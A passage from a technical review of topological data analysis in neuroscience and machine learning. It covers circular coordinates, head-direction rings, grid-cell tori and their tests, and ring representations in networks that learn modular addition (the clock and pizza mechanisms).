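   where the sum runs over all edges. The term in brackets, β(ab), is the fraction of a turn between a and b after smoothing. Adding f(b) − f(a) doesn't alter the total around any closed path, because each f appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

4. **Integrate.** Starting from any point, add up β along a path of edges. The total on reaching point a, ignoring whole turns, is its circular coordinate θ(a). This is f(a) with its whole-number part removed, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point. Two paths to the same point can differ only by whole turns, so the result doesn't depend on the path.

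In the first section's example of twelve points on a circle, consider a threshold where only neighbours are joined. If we number the points 0 to 11, one valid cocycle is 1 on the edge from point 11 back to point 0 and 0 on the other edges. The values around the loop must still add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. So β is 1/12 on every edge, f(k) = k/12, and the points get the angles 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 330°.

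Points in real data are spread less evenly. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, found that the standard formula often gave poor angles for neural recordings. Where points are dense, many parallel edges each add to the sum, so minimizing it puts most of the turn on the few edges that cross a sparse stretch. Most points then get nearly the same angle. Rybakken and colleagues multiply each squared term by a weight, which is larger for short edges and for edges that many cycles have to pass through. This spreads the angles more evenly, although they describe it as a heuristic.

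They applied the method to the same seven mice, using cells from the postsubiculum as well as the thalamus. They smoothed each cell's firing over time, kept six principal components, and thinned and denoised the point cloud to 100 points before computing the barcode. They used the longest H1 bar to assign an angle to each retained point, and gave every other moment the angle of its nearest retained point. They then repeated the analysis with less smoothing and only the cells whose firing depended on this angle.

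The result matched the tracked head direction well, which they had again kept out of the calculation. They also identified 90 moments, averaging two seconds each, when the recovered angle explained the firing better than the tracked one. In some recordings, however, the first-pass loop was hard to distinguish from noise. The second pass can't show whether such a loop is real, because selecting cells that follow a loop tends to make that loop clearer. The toolkit from He and colleagues now compares the data with shuffled recordings before it computes the angles.

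### How many cells are enough

Simulations can show how often the method succeeds, because the correct shape is known. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, simulated several kinds of cell along the recorded path of a rat. The method found the expected circle for head direction cells. The systematic tests used grid cells, whose torus the next section covers.

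About 20 idealised grid cells were enough to recover the two expected loops reliably, provided the recording lasted at least 100 seconds. Realistic random variation in spiking raised the number to about 80, and Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings may need substantially more. They did not give a similar estimate for head direction cells. Adding cells did not help when their firing patterns were too irregular, because each one added more disorder than structure.

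Kang and colleagues counted every H1 bar above the largest gap in bar lengths as real. This rule is convenient for hundreds of simulations, but it always yields at least one loop, even in noise. It can help distinguish a circle from a torus but can't establish that a point cloud has a loop.

Mixing different types of cell had several effects:

| Cells in the mixture | Result |
|---|---|
| Grid cells with cells that have no periodic pattern | Torus recovered if the other cells are fewer than twice the grid cells |
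| Grid cells with head direction cells, in balanced numbers | A combined shape with three independent loops |
| The same two types, with one far more numerous | Only the shape of the larger group |
| Two groups of grid cells with different spacing | Four loops, but only when the rat's path covers enough combinations of the two patterns |

Activations in a language model also represent many properties at once, so two rings could combine into a torus that represents no single variable. More encouragingly, when Kang and colleagues replaced individual grid cells with random weighted sums of many cells, the success rate hardly changed. A shape can therefore persist even if no single unit has an interpretable response.

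### Which variable the loop encodes

A circular coordinate gives every point an angle but doesn't show what the angle measures. In the mouse recordings, it could be the direction of the head, body or gaze, which usually turn together. Rybakken and colleagues suggest that the coordinate may differ from the tracked angle because it reflects the direction of the mouse's body, gaze or attention. Tracking errors could also explain the differences.

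Grande and Meilă introduced a method for this problem, called CIRCOL, in July 2026. The researcher supplies a list of candidate angles, each with a value at every data point. For each candidate, CIRCOL calculates the change ω(ab) along every edge, taking the shorter way around the circle. It then compares these changes with the smoothed cocycle β. For a single loop, the comparison gives

p = Σ w(ab) β(ab) ω(ab) / Σ w(ab) β(ab)²,

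where the weights w(ab) correct for uneven sampling. The number p estimates how many times the candidate turns during one trip around the loop.

On the twelve-point circle, the true angle changes by 1/12 of a turn along every edge, so p = 1. A candidate that turns twice as fast has p = 2. One that swings from 0° to 90° and back has p = 0 because its changes cancel, so CIRCOL rejects it as an explanation of the loop. Among the remaining candidates, CIRCOL chooses the one with the lowest energy, Σ w(ab) ω(ab)². The double-speed angle has four times the energy of the true one, and a noisy angle also has high energy because it jumps between neighbouring points. If the cloud has several loops, CIRCOL searches for the lowest-energy set of candidates that accounts for all of them.

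Grande and Meilă tested CIRCOL on one open-field recording from the mouse postsubiculum. The tracked head direction had a p close to 1, which confirmed that the loop followed it. In a harder test, they removed the tracked direction from the list and chose seven cells with preferred directions spread around the circle. There are 360 ways to order seven cells around a circle, ignoring rotations and reversals. Each order defines a candidate angle, and CIRCOL selected the correct one.

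A random choice had a 1 in 360 chance of succeeding, so this is good evidence that the ring contains the order of the cells. But the test was not entirely blind, because Grande and Meilă built the cloud from cells already identified as head direction cells and used the known preferred directions to choose the seven.

CIRCOL also needs a clear loop in the data, and a few outliers can obscure one. It relies on persistent cohomology, which takes a lot of computation, and it can't label open curves. The proof that its weighted sums converge to the right values assumes noise-free points on a smooth shape, with both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point growing without limit.

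CIRCOL can only choose from the candidate variables it is given. Head and body direction would both have p close to 1, so only their energies would separate them. If the true variable were missing, CIRCOL could choose a closely related one. The same would apply to a ring of months in a language model, where the candidates might include the calendar, average temperature and hours of daylight. Temperature and daylight rise and fall without completing a turn, so p would rule them out, but it would not rule out a seasonal angle that runs in step with the calendar.

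### Why this case is convincing

Much of the evidence for the head direction ring comes from outside the barcode. Theorists had predicted one loop and no cavity more than twenty years before Chaudhuri and colleagues computed the barcodes, and a different shape would have counted against the theory. A camera recorded head direction independently, so the researchers could first recover an angle from the neural activity and then check whether it matched the recorded direction.

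Head direction also made the task easier. During waking, a single angle accounted for nearly all the shared activity of the thalamic cells, and a foraging mouse faces every direction many times in half an hour, so the ring was well sampled and there was little else to obscure it. Researchers studying language models can often supply labels through their choice of prompts, but they can't count on one variable dominating the activations.

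The evidence for a circuit claim is more limited. The ring's persistence in REM sleep and the return of stray activity to the ring both support the attractor model, but these findings are observational. None of these analyses tested whether altering the cells' activity changed the mouse's behaviour.

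## Grid cells and the torus

A head direction cell encodes one angle, while grid cells encode an animal's position in two dimensions. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of several places, which form a hexagonal pattern like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all the cells' patterns have the same spacing and orientation, so one cell's pattern is a shifted copy of another's.

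Theory predicts a torus because the firing pattern of grid cells repeats across the floor. When a rat moves one full spacing along either of two pattern axes 60° apart, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate, so the joint activity returns to the same point. One rhombus-shaped tile of floor therefore covers every state of the module, and leaving the tile on one side is the same as re-entering it on the opposite side. Joining the opposite sides of a rhombus makes a torus, which has Betti numbers (1,2,1).

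The continuous attractor model is one explanation of how the cells come to share a pattern. It extends the ring of head direction cells to a sheet whose opposite edges join, and the bump of activity moves across this sheet as the animal moves. In feedforward models, each grid cell instead gets its pattern from the inputs of cells tuned to location. Both kinds of model can produce a torus while the animal explores a room, so finding one during exploration doesn't show which kind is right. Their predictions differ when the inputs change, for example during sleep. In an attractor network, the connections between grid cells should keep each cell at the same place on the torus even then.

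### Six modules in three rats

Earlier recordings had too few grid cells to show a two-dimensional surface. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats, using silicon probes with many recording sites. These included six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells. The rats foraged for crumbs in a square arena 1.5 metres wide, ran on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a small box. Gardner and colleagues left out grid cells that were also tuned to head direction, because this tuning might distort the torus, which left 65 to 165 cells per module.

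The researchers smoothed each cell's spikes over time and sampled the activity every 50 milliseconds, so each sample became a point with one coordinate per cell. They kept the 15,000 samples with the highest average firing, standardised each cell's rate and reduced the data to six principal components. They then thinned the data to 1,200 points, favouring dense regions, and computed the barcode from distances based on nearest neighbours.

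The choice of six components has a theoretical basis. An ideal hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves in different directions, and describing the position along each wave takes a sine and a cosine. In the data, components after the sixth had no grid structure. Gardner and colleagues concluded that they could not have firmly demonstrated the torus without reducing the dimension, which is consistent with the effect of high-dimensional noise on barcodes.

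For the null model, they repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times, each time shifting every cell's activity by its own random amount of time. The shifts preserve how each cell fires but destroy the coordination between cells. In the arena, all six modules had four bars longer than any in the shuffled data: one for a single piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. The same was true on the track, even though it distorted the hexagonal patterns of individual cells.

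Beating this null model shows that the cells are coordinated, but coordinated activity with a different shape could also beat it. Gardner and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic. The evidence from individual cells is more specific. The researchers used the two loops to assign each moment two circular coordinates, which gave its position on the torus. The directions of the two coordinates crossed at 60°, as the hexagonal pattern requires, and the vast majority of cells fired at a single place on the torus.

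Each cell's preferred position on the torus hardly changed between the arena and the track. With the torus computed separately in each environment, the position moved by 31.5° on average, compared with 135.8° when the cells' identities were shuffled. With one set of coordinates for both environments, it moved by 16°.

By Gardner and colleagues' measure of fit, position on the torus also predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's physical position did in five of the six modules in both environments. To avoid the bias in the similar comparison for head direction cells, they left the cell in question out of the calculation, took the coordinates from the other environment, and added noise to match the error in tracking the rat.

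### Sleep and the modules that failed

Five of the six modules had the four long bars during REM sleep, and four had them during slow-wave sleep. In these modules, the cells' preferred positions were about 30° from their waking ones on average, again far less than the 136° expected by chance.

The three failures were module S1 in both stages of sleep and module R1 in slow-wave sleep. (The letter stands for the rat and the number for the module.) Gardner and colleagues suggest that S1 had too few cells (72). This can't be the whole explanation, because module Q2 showed a torus in both stages with only 65. Spacing may also matter. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) reanalysed the arena recordings and found that modules with small spacing needed more cells to show a clear torus. S1 and R1 had the smallest spacings of the six modules,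 at around 60 cm, while Q2's was 99 cm.

R1 had 111 cells, so Gardner and colleagues looked for a mixture of cell types. They sorted the grid cells of all the modules into three classes by the timing of their spikes in the arena. In R1, the 69 cells of the "bursty" class showed a torus in slow-wave sleep, although the full set of 111 did not. Another class contained most of the cells tuned to both location and direction, and its barcode in R1 and S1 had a loop that followed head direction. The torus in the bursty class is weaker evidence than the original result, because Gardner and colleagues looked for it after the full set had failed to show one and had three classes in which to find it. But the sorting did not use the barcodes, and all three classes in R1 kept their positions on the torus between waking and sleep.

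### Why four bars are not enough

Other shapes, such as a sphere with two circles attached, can produce the same four bars as a torus, which is one reason Gardner and colleagues computed the circular coordinates. On that shape, the first coordinate changes only along one circle, the second only along the other, and neither needs to change on the sphere. The pairs of angles then trace two crossing lines on the rhombus, whereas on a torus they cover the whole rhombus.

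The cup product turns this difference into a calculation. Let α and β be the edge numbers that persistent cohomology gives for the two loops. For each triangle, with its corners a, b and c taken in a fixed order, the cup product is

α(ab) × β(bc).

Adding these values over the surface that encloses the cavity shows whether the two loops together account for the cavity. If the total is 1 modulo 2, the surface wraps around the rhombus of angle pairs an odd number of times.

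For example, a torus is a square with its opposite sides joined, and a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right divides the square into two triangles. Suppose α is 1 on the horizontal sides and 0 on the vertical ones, and β is the reverse. The lower triangle runs along the bottom and up the right side, so its value is 1 × 1 = 1. The upper triangle runs up the left side and along the top, so its value is 0 × 0 = 0, and the total is 1. For the sphere with two circles, α and β can both be 0 on every edge of the sphere, so the total is 0.

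The cup-length of a shape is the largest number of its loops and cavities whose product is not zero. It is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with two circles. In *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou wrote the first working program to compute cup-length across all thresholds. The product can be non-zero only at thresholds where both loops and the cavity exist together. Counting long bars does not check this. In one test, they attached a sphere to a torus. The longest H2 bar belonged to the sphere, and the program correctly linked the torus's two loops to the second-longest H2 bar.

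They then applied it to Gardner and colleagues' data, using 500 of the 1,200 points in each cloud. The data include 27 recordings of the same six modules. Rats Q and S each had one session per condition for each module, and rat R's three modules had a second session in the arena. The following counts group the results by condition.

| Condition | Recordings | Four long bars | Torus confirmed by cup product |
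|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wagon-wheel track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 24 | 17 |

Every module passed the stricter test at least once. R2 passed in all five of its recordings, but S1 passed in only one of four. In all 17 cases, the product came from the two longest loops and the longest cavity, which supports the original reading of those bars.

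Two of the failed recordings, R1 on the track and R3 on its second day in the arena, had all four long bars, but the cavity appeared only after the longest loop had been filled in. Ivshina and colleagues suggest that the other eight failed because of too few cells, mixed cell types or their own subsampling, and they note that the barcodes were noisy. The confirmed tori in Q2 during slow-wave sleep and on the track were less clear than others, because the product lasted over only a short range of thresholds, as it did for a deformed simulated torus.

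The activity may still form a torus when the test fails to find one. On a simulated torus with the highest noise level tried, the test never found the torus from 150 points but found it in 80 per cent of trials with 250. R3 also passed on its first day in the same arena, and its shape is unlikely to have changed overnight. Still, the test confirmed a torus in 12 of 15 waking recordings but only 5 of 12 sleeping ones, so the evidence is weakest in sleep, where attractor and feedforward models differ most.

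### Distances on the torus

Two tori can have the same topology but very different proportions. As with head direction, the attractor model predicts that equal movements of the animal move the activity equally far. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy tested this in *How high is 'high'?* using one recording, of module R2 in the arena. They joined each of 15,000 moments to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest paths through this graph. They compared the lengths of these paths with several measures of the distance between the rat's positions.

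Ordinary distance across the arena poorly matched the distance between activity patterns, because activity moves away from its starting point and then returns as the rat runs in a straight line. Folding all positions onto one rhombus worked better but overestimated distances between points near opposite edges. Joining the rhombus's opposite edges, so that a path could leave on one side and continue from the other, gave the best linear fit.

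They also tried the surface of an ordinary doughnut, with three different ratios of its two radii, and it fit much worse. A flat sheet can roll into a tube without changing distances along it, but bending the tube into a doughnut stretches or compresses it. The familiar three-dimensional pictures of grid-cell activity as a doughnut therefore distort its geometry, even where they have the right topology.

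This is good evidence that the module represents distance faithfully, at least within a tile. But it comes from a single recording, and the rhombus was estimated from the same neural activity. Some points also fell below the linear trend, which Sansford and colleagues attribute to error in that estimate.

### A ring of connections can produce a torus

*Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (Benas, Fernandez and Kropff, 2024) showed that grid cells can produce toroidal activity even when the network connecting them is not torus-shaped. The study simulated an animal exploring a square arena, with 225 input cells, each active around one place, and 100 grid cells. Connections from input cells to grid cells grew stronger when both cells were active together. Inhibition and fatigue made the grid cells take turns being active, and they developed hexagonal firing patterns.

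Benas and colleagues also gave the grid cells fixed connections to each other, arranged as a torus, a ring or a stripe with two ends. A fourth version had no such connections. They ran each version 100 times. Without the connections, the patterns had different orientations and the activity did not form a torus. All three layouts aligned the patterns about equally well.

To find the shape of the activity, the central part of the arena was divided into 625 small squares, and each cell's average firing was computed in each square. This gave one point per square, with 100 coordinates, one for each cell. The ring-shaped network had the Betti numbers of a torus, (1,2,1), in 82 of 100 runs, and the torus-shaped network had them in 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The stripe-shaped network's average barcode was also that of a torus.

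Benas and colleagues excluded the sphere with two circles without using the cup product, by checking that the cloud was two-dimensional around most of its points and had no edges or junctions. They also compared barcodes computed modulo 2 and modulo 3, which excludes the Klein bottle, a one-sided surface with Betti numbers (1,2,1) modulo 2 but (1,1,0) modulo 3. Gardner and colleagues worked modulo 47, which excludes it too. A closed two-sided surface with one piece, two loops and one cavity has to be a torus.

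A ring of connections can have this effect because the input cells already supply information about both dimensions of the arena. The ring makes neighbouring cells develop similar firing patterns, with the same spacing and orientation and a small shift between them. Followed around the ring, these shifts trace a path across the floor that ends either where it began or at another place where the first cell fires. Once all the patterns are aligned, the joint activity repeats along two axes, whatever the layout of the connections.

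Benas and colleagues recovered part of the difference by transposing the data table. They treated each neuron as a point, with its firing in the 625 squares as coordinates, and measured the distance between two neurons by how weakly their maps correlated. This analysis describes how the neurons relate to each other, whereas the first describes which patterns of activity occur together in the population.

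| Connections between grid cells | Places as points | Neurons as points |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | (1,2,1) in 76 runs | (1,2,1) in 27 runs, (1,2,0) in 69 |
| Ring | (1,2,1) in 82 runs | (1,1,0) in 86 runs |
| Stripe | torus in the average barcode | (1,0,0) in 97 runs |

The analysis usually found two loops for the torus, one for the ring and none for the stripe, which separated the three layouts well. The cavity was much harder to find, possibly because 100 neurons are too few points. Gardner and colleagues recorded modules of similar size, so the same analysis of real cells might also miss the cavity.

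This analysis also depends on an orderly network layout. In a further simulation, Benas and colleagues connected the grid cells through 20 short, overlapping chains of ten randomly chosen cells. The patterns still aligned, but the cells' shifts had no characteristic arrangement, so the connections could not be inferred from them.

Similarly, a language model's activations at one layer might form a torus because of the input to that layer, even if there is no torus in the weights. Treating units as points may provide a useful second view, but the simulations suggest that it may not reveal the wiring. However, researchers can read a language model's weights directly, which Gardner and colleagues could not do with a rat's connections.

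### Oscillations and the choice of moments

Simulations by di Sarra and colleagues produce a torus even with no connections between grid cells. To compare barcodes, they score how closely each one resembles the barcode of an ideal torus. They make the reference barcode by keeping the two longest H1 bars and the longest H2 bar and shrinking all the others. They then rescale both barcodes and subtract the bottleneck distance between them from 1. This gives one score for loops and one for the cavity, each between 0 and 1.

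In the arena recordings, the modules' scores varied widely even though all of them had passed the shuffling test. Most recordings scored above 0.6 for both loops and cavity, but S1 scored only 0.34 for its cavity, and R3 on its second day scored 0.45 for its loops. That R3 recording was also the only one in the arena to fail the cup-product test. Including cells tuned to head direction nearly doubled the number of cells in R1's first-day recording but reduced its loop score from 0.75 to 0.23.

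di Sarra and colleagues then moved every spike by a random amount of time. Once the typical shift exceeded a critical value, between 103 and 484 milliseconds depending on the module, the torus disappeared. The cells' average maps of the arena stayed about as hexagonal as before. The critical shifts are similar to the periods of two brain rhythms, theta at about 8 cycles per second and eta at about 4, so di Sarra and colleagues suspected that the rhythms help to produce the torus.

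This experiment shows that hexagonal average maps are not sufficient for a torus, but it doesn't show that rhythms play a role. Moving each spike independently also separates spikes that different cells fired together, and each point in the cloud depends on which cells are active at the same moment, while an average map does not. The critical shift was larger in modules with larger spacing, where a rat takes longer to cross a firing place, and this would also fit simple blurring.

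They tested this more directly by simulating spikes from 75 independent cells, which had the same hexagonal pattern at different shifts, along the path of a real rat. When the firing rates of all the cells rose and fell together at 4 and 8 cycles per second, the barcodes closely resembled the real ones. Without these rhythms, the scores were lower and varied more between runs. Long bars could still occur, but the cavity typically appeared at about the threshold where the longest loops disappeared, which would leave little or no range for a cup product.

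The effect of the rhythms depends partly on which moments enter the analysis. Gardner and colleagues kept the moments with the most activity. When di Sarra and colleagues chose moments at random from the same recordings, the scores fell sharply. Random selection also lowered the scores in the simulation with rhythms, but raised them in the simulation without rhythms. Their explanation is that the busiest moments in a rhythmic population come at the peaks of the rhythm, when the pattern of activity is regular. In independent cells without rhythms, the busiest moments often occur when many cells happen to fire more than usual.

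A routine step to make the calculation manageable can therefore affect whether the torus appears. The equivalent for language model activations would be keeping only the tokens with the largest activations. A study that does this should also report the result for a random selection of tokens.

The simulation also shows that a torus can appear in the arena without an attractor network, but it doesn't explain how real cells come to share the same spacing and orientation, because di Sarra and colleagues gave all the simulated cells the same values from the start. They regard their results as more consistent with feedforward models but accept that connections between grid cells might stabilise the pattern.

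### Sleep and one-dimensional running

The evidence for an attractor network therefore depends on how grid cells behave when information about location is missing or changes. Both sets of simulations supply that information throughout. Benas and colleagues describe the torus in their ring network as a compromise between the connections and the inputs, and they did not simulate sleep. In a sleeping rat, the cells that normally signal location no longer keep the same relations to each other, yet Gardner and colleagues found that grid cells kept their usual places on the torus. A feedforward model does not predict this, and a network with only a ring of connections would need another source for the second dimension.

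Benas and colleagues point to an experiment that might favour simpler connections. While mice ran on a wheel in complete darkness with their heads fixed, activity in the entorhinal cortex went through slow cycles lasting from tens of seconds to minutes. A cycle is one-dimensional, so they suggest it could reflect a ring or a stripe of connections.

Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, found a torus in similar conditions. They first grouped cells whose activity was correlated over time, without using the animal's location. To check the method, they applied it to rat R, whose 483 grid cells had no recognisable shape when plotted together. It picked out 75 cells whose activity formed three loops. One loop followed head direction, and the other two followed the axes of the hexagonal pattern.

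Hermansen and colleagues then analysed mice that had explored an open arena and run on a wheel. A group of 211 cells had the four bars of a torus in both settings, and each cell kept its place on the torus. In other recordings, head-fixed mice ran on a wheel along a straight virtual track. One mouse had three groups, of 25, 49 and 65 cells, and each had the bars of a torus. In another 118 recordings, they identified 17 more such groups.

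A straight track has only one dimension, so the animal's current task doesn't account for the torus. The activity could still cover the whole surface because a long straight path can wind around the torus many times, leaving a rhombus on one side and re-entering on the other. The smallest groups had fewer cells than the roughly 80 that Kang and colleagues found necessary in realistic simulations, so their barcodes alone are weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because the cells in those groups also kept their places on the torus when the visual cues became faint or the track went dark.

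The alignment between the torus and the track was much less stable. It sometimes drifted without any change in the experiment. It also disappeared when the researchers reduced the contrast of the visual cues and returned when they restored the contrast. When they halved the movement of the virtual track relative to the wheel, the activity travelled further around the torus on each trial in 14 of 15 groups. Self-motion and visual cues thus both affected the activity's position on the torus, while the torus persisted.

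These results make it less likely that the torus comes only from current information about location. They don't necessarily conflict with the slow cycles in darkness, because Hermansen and colleagues looked within selected groups of cells, while the cycles involved the wider population. The simplest explanation is that connections between cells preserve a two-dimensional arrangement, but Gardner and colleagues leave open whether those connections have an orderly layout or were learned in an initially random network. Testing this would require mapping the connections, or disrupting some of them and measuring how the activity changes.

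## Small networks with known answers

Researchers can more easily test whether a shape reveals the computation behind it in a small artificial network than in a rat's brain, because they can train hundreds of copies of the network and choose data or a task whose structure they already know.

### Classifiers trained on known shapes

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained networks to separate two entangled classes of points. They built the data themselves, so they knew the Betti numbers of each class.

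| Data set | Shape of the class they tracked | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine flat discs, each filling a hole in the other class | (9,0,0) |
| D-II | Nine solid rings, each linked with a ring of the other class | (9,9,0) |
| D-III | Nine hollow spheres, each between a ball and a larger sphere of the other class | (9,0,9) |

Each layer multiplied its input by a matrix of weights, added a constant vector and applied an activation function to every coordinate. Naitzat and colleagues compared three activation functions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, leaky ReLU multiplies them by 0.2, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks correctly classified every training point and about 99.99 per cent of new points.

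They measured the distance between points by counting steps along a graph that joined each point to its nearest neighbours. They chose a number of neighbours and a distance threshold that gave the correct Betti numbers for the input, then kept both fixed at every layer. With this method, stretching the whole point cloud doesn't affect the result, but it gives Betti numbers at one threshold instead of a barcode.

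The Betti numbers fell from layer to layer and nearly always reached (1,0,0) by the output. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest. Images of handwritten zeros showed a similar pattern. The table gives the sum of the Betti numbers for these images at a threshold of 1.5.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
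| ReLU | 525 | 6 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 16 | 1 |
| tanh | 525 | 145 | 9 |

At a threshold of 3.5, however, the sum was already 1 at the input, so it could not fall further. For real data, where nobody knows the correct Betti numbers, the drop in the sum depends heavily on the threshold.

Naitzat and colleagues use topology to explain the difference between activation functions. ReLU can map many points to one, which can merge pieces and close holes. The tanh function is one-to-one and has a continuous inverse, so it preserves topology. The researchers attribute the topological changes in tanh networks to rounding errors.

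This explanation doesn't work for leaky ReLU, which is also one-to-one with a continuous inverse. In a network with 15 neurons in every hidden layer, the weight matrices between those layers are square and almost always invertible. Leaky ReLU therefore can't normally merge pieces or close loops before the final layer, yet the measured Betti numbers fell well before that. The layers must have stretched and squeezed the cloud enough to change which points were neighbours.

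Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, separated the two effects for ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and applies a linear map plus a constant within each one, so Beshkov could calculate which inputs from different regions the network sends to exactly the same output. Gluing those inputs together and counting the holes in the result does not require measuring distances between activations.

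With 7,500 to 8,000 points per data set, Beshkov reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers. With the gluing method, the fall was much more gradual on all three data sets, and Beshkov concludes that the earlier counts probably described geometry rather than topology. The gluing method can also err, because it checks only regions that contain data and can match a data point to a location where no data could lie. Still, the result weakens the claim that the early layers rapidly change the topology.

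Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, had difficulty following a twisted torus through a small classifier. The torus's features remained partly visible in the first two layers, but the third layer of the ReLU network was too noisy for a barcode. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) normalises the distances at each layer but still uses a fixed threshold, so its Betti numbers could reflect changes in geometry as well as topology.

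A classifier doesn't need to simplify the topology of its data, as long as a flat boundary can separate the classes at the final layer. A task is a more informative test if constructing a particular shape helps the network solve it.

### Rings for modular addition

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by n. With n = 12, this is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 11 comes just before 0. Each symbol has an embedding, a list of typically 128 numbers that training adjusts. The network outputs a score, or logit, for every possible answer c.

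In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with n = 113 on 30 per cent of all pairs. It quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

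The trained embeddings contained rings. On a ring with frequency f, the number a has the angle

θa = 2πfa/n

and the coordinates (cos θa, sin θa). With f = 1 the numbers lie around the ring in order, while with f = 14 each number is 14/113 of a turn from the one before. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Persistent homology can detect the change from memorisation to generalisation during training. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) computed barcodes of the embeddings of transformers with n = 197. The longest H1 bar stayed at about 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. As a control, they shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10 per cent shuffled, the transformer still generalised and the bar still grew. With 20 per cent or more, it failed to generalise within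 the training time, and the signal disappeared.

The link between the loop and generalisation is convincing. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) adds evidence that the points are arranged around the loop in numerical order. As the loop appeared, the correlation between each point's angle and its label approached 1.

The ring is not universal in networks that learn modular addition, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues applied a strict test of circularity to transformers that had learned the task perfectly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer models passed, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the models that failed arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

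### The clock and the pizza

Even when the embeddings form rings, a network can use them in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues proposed that theirs adds the two angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. It can do so by multiplying coordinates:

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb
sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

The network then gives each candidate answer c the logit

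cos(θa + θb − θc),

which is largest when c is the correct answer. Many wrong answers score almost as well on a single ring, but they differ from ring to ring. Adding the logits from all five rings leaves the correct answer clearly ahead.

The formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing parts of the logits gave causal support for this account. The network's predictions became much worse when any one of the five frequencies was removed, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss, the error that training minimises, by 70 per cent.

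Zhong and colleagues found evidence of another method, which they called the pizza. Using n = 59, they compared two kinds of one-layer transformer. One learned its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes, while the other gave every token the same constant weight. Learned attention can multiply information about a by information about b, whereas constant attention can only add the two.

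Adding two points on a ring gives

cos θa + cos θb = 2 cos((θa − θb)/2) cos((θa + θb)/2)
sin θa + sin θb = 2 cos((θa − θb)/2) sin((θa + θb)/2)

The sum therefore lies on the line through the centre at angle (θa + θb)/2, and its length is

2|cos((θa − θb)/2)|.

The sum has length 2 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are on opposite sides of the ring. If the angles can take any value, the sums fill a disc of radius 2. The angles θa = ψ + δ and θb = ψ − δ, where cos δ = r/2, give the point at distance r from the centre and angle ψ.

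The table shows some pairs with the answer 6 on an ordinary clock face, with n = 12 and f = 1.

| Pair | Angles | Length of the sum | Direction of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 90°, 90° | 2 | 90° |
| 2 + 4 | 60°, 120° | 1.73 | 90° |
| 1 + 5 | 30°, 150° | 1 | 90° |
| 7 + 11 | 210°, 330° | 1 | 270° |
| 0 + 6 | 0°, 180° | 0 | none |

All the pairs lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. The network still has to treat the two slices as one answer, which it can do with absolute values. For any angle t,

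|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most about 0.17. If (x, y) is the average of the two embeddings, then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos((θa − θb)/2)| cos(θa + θb). The same calculation with axes turned by 45° gives the sine. Absolute values are easy for a network with ReLU, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is

|cos((θa − θb)/2)| cos(θa + θb − θc).

The first factor, which distinguishes this formula from the clock formula, makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart on the ring and leaves no information when they are exactly opposite. For example, 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 both land at the centre of the disc, although their answers are 6 and 8. Using several rings reduces this problem, because numbers opposite on one ring are usually not opposite on another.

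Zhong and colleagues used this difference to classify networks:

- **Distance irrelevance** is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. The pizza formula predicts a low value, because a − b determines that logit.
- **Gradient symmetricity** measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit in the same way. Adding the embeddings treats them alike and gives a value near 1. Multiplying them generally does not.
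- **Circle isolation** keeps only some of the rings in the embeddings and checks which pairs the network still gets right.

| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with three rings | 91.4% | 100% |

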